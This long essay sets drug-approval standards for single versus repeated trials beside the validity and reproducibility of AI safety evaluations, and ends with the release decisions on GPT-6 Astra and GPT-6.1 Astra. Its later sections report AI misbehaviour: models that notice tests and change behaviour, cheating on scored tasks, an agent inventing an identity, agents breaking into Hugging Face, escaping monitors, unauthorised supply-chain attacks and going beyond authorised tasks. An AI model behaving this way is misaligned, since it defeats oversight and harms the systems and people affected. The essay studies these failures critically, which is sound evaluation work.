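Vesnarinone is a harder case. Its p-value of 0.002 is slightly above 0.00125, but EMEA set no figure, and an assessor could reasonably have called 0.002 "considerably stronger" than 0.05. The benefit was large, and few outcomes matter more than survival. The main warning sign was that the researchers had stopped using a dose of 120 milligrams a day because too many patients taking it died. Doctors were also unsure how the drug worked, which Prasad and Makary would count as a reason for another trial. A careful assessor might have insisted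 on one, but that is easier to see once the second result is known.

Ioannidis (2005) gives a rough idea of how often a second trial contradicts the first, which famous reversals don't show. He followed up 39 highly cited randomised trials that had reported an effective treatment. For nine of them, nearly a quarter, later research either contradicted the result or found a smaller benefit. The share may be lower for trials in general, because journals and doctors pay most attention to striking results, which are more likely to be exaggerated.

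### Confirmatory evidence

Without a second trial, confirmatory evidence has to supply some of the assurance that trial would have given. The kinds of evidence that the FDA has accepted or discussed can each be unreliable for different reasons.

Studies of mechanism can show that a drug reaches its target and changes the body as expected, but the change may not help the patient. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the main comparison of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which included 1,498 patients, 63 people taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo.

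Evidence from a closely related disease, or from other drugs of the same class, comes from real patients and avoids that problem. But using it means assuming that the two diseases or drugs behave alike, which is in doubt if the new drug has an unexpected side effect. Using animal models requires a similar assumption about animals and people.

Records of how a disease progresses without treatment can show that patients rarely recover on their own. Data from ordinary medical care can show how people fare on the drug outside a trial, but doctors choose who gets it, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. Early trials can show that a higher dose has a larger effect, but they tend to be small or short.

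The table of trial plans shows roughly how strong the confirmatory evidence needs to be. If one in ten drugs works, an ordinary trial leaves the odds that the drug works at 4 to 1. To match two trials, the confirmatory evidence would have to be 36 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. An animal model that gives favourable results for 60% of working drugs and 30% of useless ones has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which would raise the odds to 8 to 1. If half of drugs work and the regulator needs odds of 99 to 1, confirmatory evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.75 is enough.

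Regulators also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a company takes drugs into trials only after they have worked in mice, that success is already part of the starting probability that a drug in its trials works, so it can't also help to confirm a trial's result. Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology makes a second trial less necessary, which is plausible if better biology means that more of the drugs entering trials work. A regulator who accepts that argument should then ask for confirmatory evidence beyond the biology that justified the trial.

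### Imatinib

Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia. It blocks the abnormal protein that makes white blood cells multiply in this cancer. They note that the FDA approved the drug in 2001 because of its effect on blood counts, a surrogate outcome. American statistics later showed a dramatic change in deaths from the disease, and Swedish data showed patients' life expectancy returning to normal.

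Imatinib shows how strong evidence can be without even one randomised trial. Blood counts in chronic myeloid leukaemia don't return to normal by themselves, but they did in about nine out of ten patients who took imatinib in the early phase of the disease after the standard drug had failed. A randomised trial of 1,106 patients, published in 2003, supported this finding. After 18 months, doctors could find no cells with the abnormal chromosome in 76% of patients on imatinib, compared with 14.5% on the older treatment.

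The FDA approved imatinib on three pivotal trials, not one. They had about 1,000 patients at different stages of the disease, and none included a control group. The national statistics came years after the approval, so they couldn't have informed it. Prasad and Makary also give a surrogate outcome as a reason for requiring another trial. The imatinib approval is little help in judging a drug that lowers the death rate from 20% to 17%, because a regulator can't detect a benefit of that size without a control group and a lot of patients.

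### Critics and replies

Kaplan thinks approval on fewer studies may bring drugs to patients sooner but raises concerns about the strength of the evidence for safety and effectiveness. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that nobody knows whether the new default will cause the surge in drug development that Prasad and Makary expect. It also asked whether the policy was more than the personal view of two officials. The International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* makes the related legal objection that so large a change belonged in formal guidance with public comment.

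Prasad and Makary reply that the FDA approved unsafe and ineffective drugs even when it asked for two trials, and that extra trials don't help if they are all badly designed. Both points are true, but neither shows that two good trials are no better than one. Vesnarinone's first trial was randomised and placebo-controlled, but only another trial showed that the drug was killing people.

They also expect reviewers to examine a trial more closely when it is the only one they have to read. That depends on having enough reviewers. DeGette told the House hearing that the FDA lost 3,500 jobs in early 2025, though it is now hiring thousands of people. Closer reading would help reviewers spot a poor control group or missing data, but not a result due to chance or a fault that left no trace in the records.

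The strongest argument for relying on one trial is that it costs less, but how much less depends on the evidence the regulator requires from it. Companies often run two pivotal trials at the same time, so dropping one doesn't always save years. If the remaining trial has to give the same protection against a false positive and the same power as the two together, it needs about 800 of the original 1,000 patients. The company can halve the number of patients only if the regulator accepts weaker evidence.

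Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. If half the patients in a 1,000-person trial take the drug and none of them has a serious reaction, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 0.6%. In a 500-person trial with the same split and result, the bound is 1.2%. In its June draft, the FDA says that some drugs may need a larger or longer trial, or an additional one, to establish safety.

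The acceptable risk of a wrong approval depends on the disease. For diseases that are severe, rare or lack a good treatment, the FDA may accept more than the usual 2.5% chance of a false positive if the company and the agency agree on it beforehand. Raising it to 5% would increase the power of an ordinary trial from 90% to 94%. If half of such drugs work, the odds that a successful one works would fall from 36:1 to 19:1, still far higher than a dying patient with no other treatment needs. Millions of people may take a new drug for mild high blood pressure for decades, and it has many good alternatives. Wrongly approving such a drug does far more harm than delaying it by a year, so a second trial is easier to justify.

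## Whether AI evaluations are valid and reproducible

Suppose an evaluator sends an AI model 520 requests for harmful help and the model refuses them all. The result shows how the model responds to those requests, but a company that wants to release the model needs to know how it will respond to millions of others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three requirements for predicting this from the test. The test must have enough samples to tell a real difference from luck. Its inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. The model's good behaviour must also generalise beyond the test items, because it may have learned only to pass the test.

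Two of these criteria correspond to statistical significance and external validity in the European list for relying on a single drug trial. Generalising beyond the test items matters more for AI, because developers can train a model to pass a test, which isn't possible with a drug.

### Enough samples

AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By the 3/n rule, a clean run on it puts the harm rate, the share of such prompts that get a harmful answer, below about 0.6%. Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a model with harm rate p to one with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts, in favour of the better model, is

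[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the official in the worked example, who starts at odds of 4 to 1 and needs 99 to 1.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Chance that the worse model gives 520 clean answers | Clean prompts the official needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 0.5% | 637 |
| 0.1% | 1.30 | 59% | 6,413 |
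| 0.01% | 1.03 | 95% | 64,172 |

AdvBench is almost large enough to test for a harm that occurs in 1% of requests, but a clean run provides almost no evidence about one that occurs once in 10,000. The 637 prompts in the first row are about twice the 320 clean trials that the same official needed earlier, because the alternative in the earlier case was a system that never failed.

Kaur applied calculations like these to eight widely used test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without giving one. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite would need about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the eight has. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved an older model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts for each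 model. With the eight suites, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions because published estimates are scarce. Not every suite tests for harmful answers. The smallest measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and the largest is a multiple-choice quiz. The figures show what a test of each size could detect and don't rank the suites by quality.

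Prompts that reword one request aren't independent trials. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone else to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters for a release, because users receive individual answers. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 answers) to 1.2% (20 answers).

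### Inputs that represent real use

A model that gives no harmful responses to one kind of prompt in a test could still give them at any rate to another kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions.

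This is less of a problem than it sounds, because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful help. A collection of attacks should look different from ordinary traffic, and it might still be close to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks that could be used to check this, and would rather someone built one than enlarged the existing benchmarks.

To save money, evaluators of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) often have a second model play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and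 better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, which a developer could easily miss by testing only with simulated customers.

### Beyond the test items

A model may refuse a harmful request in its usual wording but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Such a model has learned to refuse certain phrases, and a test made of those phrases will overstate its safety. Kaur wants developers to report how consistently a model responds when the wording changes, and how it handles types of attack that were not in the original test.

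Public tests make this requirement hard to meet because their questions can end up in the training data of later models. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely accepted test of 500 programming problems in which a computer checks each solution by running test code. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which inflates scores. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the test code rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

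The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since the auditors picked problems that were hard for models. But about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty, so a model that solved every problem without having memorised the expected solutions could have scored as low as 84%. A model that had memorised them could have scored higher. Developers had been comparing models on differences much smaller than 16 percentage points.

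Flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified are probably common. Caban cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of the seven, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. An evaluator could have found that fault in an afternoon by running such an agent, as a chemist runs a blank sample.

### No stock of dangerous models

A toxicologist can test a new method on chemicals that are known to burn skin. An AI evaluator would need 59 models known to be dangerous in the relevant way to match the number of unsafe items required in the earlier example, and nobody has such a collection. A few developers make most of the powerful models, so even a large set would contain many closely related models that might all pass or fail together. For the worst harms, proving that a model is dangerous could require causing the harm.

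Evaluators can't measure how good their tests are without dangerous models to try them on. Suppose a team of expert attackers can break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being acceptable is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs in 0.1% of answers. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, because the team may be able to break everything. Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability, but almost none report how often their tests detect it.

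One substitute is to make an ordinary model unsafe. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare models for Norwegian public services, where no suitable safety test existed. They used copies of each model with the ability to refuse removed. In their most reliable set-ups, a randomly chosen run of the normal model scored higher than a run of the altered one at least 89% of the time.

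The scoring method can therefore recognise a blatantly unsafe model. This is an easy test, because a model that refuses nothing is like the strong acids the OECD tells toxicologists to leave out of their studies. Gautam and colleagues write that the check shows only that the scores respond to how the model behaves, and that experts would still have to establish whether those scores reflect safety in a real public service.

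### Undetected ability

A test for a dangerous ability wrongly clears a model if it fails to bring out an ability the model has. Even if the testing software works, the model may misunderstand the instructions or refuse because of safeguards that an attacker could later get around. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI institute (UK AISI), lists ways to draw out more ability, including better prompts, extra training and software that lets the model use files or the internet. Writing before February 2025, the institute thought it was still far from finding the most that a determined attacker could get from a model, and it considered the science too young to certify any system as safe.

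The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. In 2025 a group of government institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model solved 49% of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 57%. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, a single attempt will miss that ability 70% of the time, whereas ten attempts will miss it only 3% of the time.

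Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting the prompts until it does well on the questions whose results they plan to report. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

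### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas a chemical reacts the same way in a validation study as in a factory. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). The report also found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

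When Seah and colleagues tested agents on simulated office and fraud tasks, at least seven answers in the English tests suggested that the agent had noticed the simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against misuse. Much of this came from unrealistic tools, which better design could fix. Recognizing a simulation can cause either kind of error. An agent may do something harmful because it thinks the situation is fictional, or it may behave well because it expects someone to check.

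Seven is a minimum because it counts only cases in which the agent wrote something revealing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and says researchers are still working on how to measure this.

More tests of the same kind don't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would behave safely throughout, the likelihood ratio of a clean record can't exceed 10, as with the instrument that might be broken. The official in the worked example could therefore never get past odds of 40 to 1. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests could raise that limit.

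### Running the same evaluation again

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one evaluation can give different scores. Some variation remains even with the randomness setting at zero, because of how providers process requests in batches.

Gautam and colleagues measured this variation with eight Norwegian scenarios and a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each evaluation ten times. For models with normal safeguards, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed from it by 0.9 points. They concluded that ten runs were enough for their intended comparisons, which involved differences of 5 to 20 points.

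The 8.3 is informative, but the 0.9 adds nothing to it, because leaving out one of ten runs moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. It is more useful to estimate how far the average of ten runs would be from the average of a very long series. If the runs are independent, that distance is typically almost 3 points, and the measured difference between two such models would typically be off by about 4. Ten runs are then enough to confirm a 20-point difference, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

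Many evaluators do much less than this. For their main results on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah and colleagues ran each model once in each language.

### Who marks the answers

Deciding whether a long conversation was safe takes more judgment than marking multiple-choice answers. Evaluators often give this job to another AI model, called a judge. In the fraud and leak tests, Seah and colleagues compared two judges with human markers. In 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans about whether the agent had passed. The other disagreed in 23% to 41%.

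The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human markers failed them for going along with the task, while a judge sometimes passed them because they hadn't finished it. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

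Two markers, like two laboratories, can often agree by chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 35% of the agents' attempts passed. If a judge also passed 35%, the two would agree on 54.5% of tasks by chance. A disagreement rate of 15% would then give a kappa of 0.67, and a rate of 41% would give 0.10. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a closely related measure for any score that decides whether a company may deploy a system. Even the best result here, 0.67, is below that minimum.

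Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. Some of the papers also had a computer mark each answer by a fixed rule, so there was no second marker to compare.

A weak judge can be especially bad at noticing the failures that matter most. Gautam and colleagues compared several judges with a version of GPT-5. The smallest gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 considered serious. Two larger judges did this about 10% of the time. GPT-5 itself did it 4% of the time when it rated the failures again, so even a perfect imitation of it would have missed a few. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, so they don't establish whether its ratings were correct.

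### One model, several scores

A score can depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory during long tasks.

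Both scores can be right because they measure different things. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the score from the standard harness, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. The 99.9% score shows what the model can do with a good harness. If a regulator had set a limit of 80% without specifying a harness, the model would have scored below it with one harness and above it with the other on the same day.

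The other case concerns cheating, in which a model gets a passing mark without doing the work, for example by finding a solution file left on the test computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how many hours the work takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

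Counting cheated runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest, more than 23 times as large. An employer who wants the work done should count them as failures, but that may underrate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. METR had also said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so at least two of the three figures are very uncertain.

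In each case, one organisation produced all the scores and explained why they differed. If two organisations had each published one score, readers might have thought that one of the organisations had made a mistake.

### The joint testing exercises

Government AI institutes have compared their methods directly. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and later renamed it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises and reports finding none after those.

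The first was a small ring trial. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results for two of the tests:

| Institute | School mathematics problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
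| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

In mathematics, Singapore's first result implied an error rate of 10.1%, nearly three times the American figure of 3.6%. The institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to two differences unrelated to mathematics. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they gave the model different amounts of space to work in. The American and British institutes had reported margins of error of about half a percentage point, which reflected only the variation within their own tests. Anyone relying on those margins would have badly underestimated how much another institute's result might differ.

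The gap in reading comprehension arose because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions, not because of a bug. The same model therefore seemed more capable when a team worked harder to bring out its ability.

This ring trial was very small, with only three laboratories and one model. It shows that institutes can disagree by several points on a simple public test, but not how much they usually disagree. It also shows the value of exchanging records, because each institute's result had looked reasonable by itself.

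The second exercise, in February 2025, covered testing in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu.

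The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents rather than conversations, and the United States did not take part. In one half, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, chance can shift a score by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance. Faulty translation added more noise, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool.

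The other institutes translated the material and marked the answers, but Singapore ran the main tests. This made the languages easier to compare, but the results can't show whether another institute would have got the same scores if it had run the tests with its own harness.

In the other half, institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time, as chemists do in ruggedness testing. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. More randomness made one of the two models worse and did not affect the other. One model reached its text limit in 81% of its failures on the harder exercises, but doubling the limit hardly helped. The choice of exercises mattered more than any setting. These results are reassuring about small changes to a harness, but they come from only two models, and a harness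 with better memory made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

### The network's best-practice guide

The network's July 2026 guide, which draws on this experience, tells evaluators to decide first what they are measuring, run each question several times and check AI judges against human markers. They should also keep complete records, including the code, the exact version of the model and the company that hosted it. The host matters because two companies can offer nominally the same model with different abilities, for example if one compresses it to save money.

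Following this advice would have prevented or quickly exposed most of the disagreements in the 2024 exercise. But the guide covers only automated tests, mainly of ability, and assumes that evaluators use existing questions. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps real people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. For tests of agents, it says that many of its practices apply but refers readers elsewhere for the details. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an institute could follow every step and still not know how much disagreement with another institute is acceptable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

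### Whether reproducibility should be compulsory

A second evaluator can't repeat a test without the prompts, settings and marking rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that AI developers often withhold these for their most important claims. A company may publish only a summary when it reports that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, while researchers normally publish the code and data when they report progress on a standard image-recognition test.

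One proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to require authors to list every safety claim they make about a powerful model and say which system they tested and under what conditions. By default, authors would publish enough for others to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven independent experts would examine the material instead. If authors couldn't show the material even to the panel, they could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

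Publishing a test can be dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains questions, and perhaps correct answers, that would help a person trying to make one. Canada's AI institute, whose paper UK AISI summarises, favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber material. Publication can also spoil a harmless test, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, because later models may train on the questions.

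Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some tests must stay secret but argue that secrecy doesn't rule out independent checking. Medical ethics boards already review patients' records without publishing them. Confidential review answers the objection to compulsory publication. A company that refuses even that has a weaker claim, which seems fair because it is asking other people to bear a risk based on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

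The proposed panel would examine at most five papers a year in its pilot. It would also miss the many safety claims that appear in companies' own reports, which no conference reviews. Companies that disliked the rules could publish more of their results that way. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the credibility of peer review, but a company in a hurry to release a model may value it less.

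Repeating the test can also reveal errors that a panel reading the files might miss. A panel might notice an unreasonable threshold or a missing error margin, but it would have been much less likely to notice that Singapore's program was misreading the model's answers. The institutes discovered this because three of them had run the test and got different results. A government institute could rerun a dangerous test on secure computers, with its own harness and judge, and publish only the two scores and an explanation of any difference.

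## Approving or deploying an AI system on one evaluation

One credible bad result can be enough to stop the release of an AI system, but one good result is rarely enough to permit it. The reasons are the consequences of each possible mistake and what tests for dangerous abilities can detect.

### Why stopping takes less evidence

If releasing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release a system only when the chance that it is dangerous is 1% or less.

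A bad result is usually stronger evidence than a good one. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may just have run out of time or lacked a tool. Suppose a test finds a dangerous ability in half of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those that don't. If the odds that a model is safe are 4 to 1 before the test, a good result raises them to only about 8 to 1, while a bad result makes the model more than 12 times as likely to be dangerous as safe.

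A bad result from this test could outweigh a lot of earlier evidence. If other tests had raised the odds of safety to 199 to 1, a bad result would cut those odds to 4 to 1. But this holds only if the test rarely reports the ability in harmless models. If it did so in 30% of them, the odds would fall only to 119 to 1, and the developer could still release the model.

Developers can reduce the asymmetry by limiting the harm a false clearance would do. If a company gives a model to a few hundred vetted customers, a false clearance might be only nine times as bad as a false alarm, and odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe would be enough.

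### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development too. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

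On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and assessments by experts. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

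"Cannot rule out" is a low bar for action, because OpenAI didn't have to show that Astra was Critical, or even that it probably was. If OpenAI had needed to prove that Astra was Critical, work would have continued under the old rules until someone could demonstrate a finished attack.

OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: automated tests, exercises supervised by the company's own experts, and tests by Irregular, an outside security firm.

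The automated tests alone would have been hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

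In the supervised exercises, experts watched for safety but couldn't give Astra hints. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One could argue that Astra fell short of the definition, which requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI was still reasonable to apply the label, because applying it wrongly would have led to some delay and extra safeguards, while wrongly withholding it could have made an automated hacking tool generally available.

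### Permission to release Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September despite the Critical finding, after deciding that the safeguards were good enough. The company needed good results to make that decision, and it reported at least four kinds of evidence. It tested whether Astra refused harmful requests, had internal and external red-teamers attack it, checked whether it respected limits on its work, and ran it on more than 54,000 simulated tasks taken from the company's own use.

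No single safeguard would have justified releasing Astra. It refused 91.5% of cyber requests in tests designed to get around its training, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to check requests and monitors what the model does.

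OpenAI based another test on an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the evaluation, while Astra never did.

In simulations by the British government's AI institute, by contrast, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a software supplier, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Both the institute's finding and OpenAI's may be correct, because the tasks were different and the institute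 counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could do worse without trying more often. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought better of Astra than the combined evidence justifies. The institute reported its figures on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. The card also reports that Astra could sometimes escape the company's monitors when told to try. This weakens the case for the release, which depends partly on monitoring, although OpenAI found such behaviour mainly in tests that asked for it.

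### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on much less evidence. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised task and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name.

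OpenAI therefore cited only one kind of evidence, internal tests of the model's behaviour. The news reports agree with one another, but they all trace back to OpenAI's own statements, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Withholding the new model also did fairly little harm, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. Suppose that improvement is worth a tenth as much as having a model at all. If releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as withholding the only model, it is 90 times as bad as withholding the upgrade, and the required probability of safety rises from 90% to about 99%. Developers should therefore demand more evidence for an upgrade than for a first model with the same dangers.

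Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. The same persistence may have made it continue without permission. A company that tested only whether it finished its work would have seen an improvement and probably released the model.

A developer's evaluation of its own model is more believable when the model fails than when it passes. OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong reason to keep releasing models because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The "cannot rule out" finding is less clearly against the company's interest, because a reputation for dangerous ability can also attract customers.

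### Precaution in biology

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company used red-teaming, outside testing, earlier laboratory studies and four sets of questions about laboratory work. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

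| Questions about | Threshold | Score as run | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two thresholds on its raw scores and three when refusals are counted as correct. The adjusted scores are too high if Astra refused some questions it couldn't have answered, but the raw scores are too low if an attacker can get around the refusals. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and called the High level precautionary. It also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would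 help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

The decision that Astra was not Critical in biology was harder to justify. The Critical level covers helping experts develop new threats. OpenAI relied on four tests in which Astra predicted the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and far below it on three. But OpenAI admits that thresholds for such tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Because all four tests measure prediction, they may all be misleading in the same way if the real obstacle to developing a new biological weapon is something else.

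SecureBio, a non-profit, also tested Astra, which got record scores on some tasks but scored lower than Sol on another. One of Astra's answers was the first to get full marks in a test of evading the checks on orders for genetic material, though experts doubted that it would work well in practice. These results are a reason to hold OpenAI's conclusion less firmly, though they don't contradict it.

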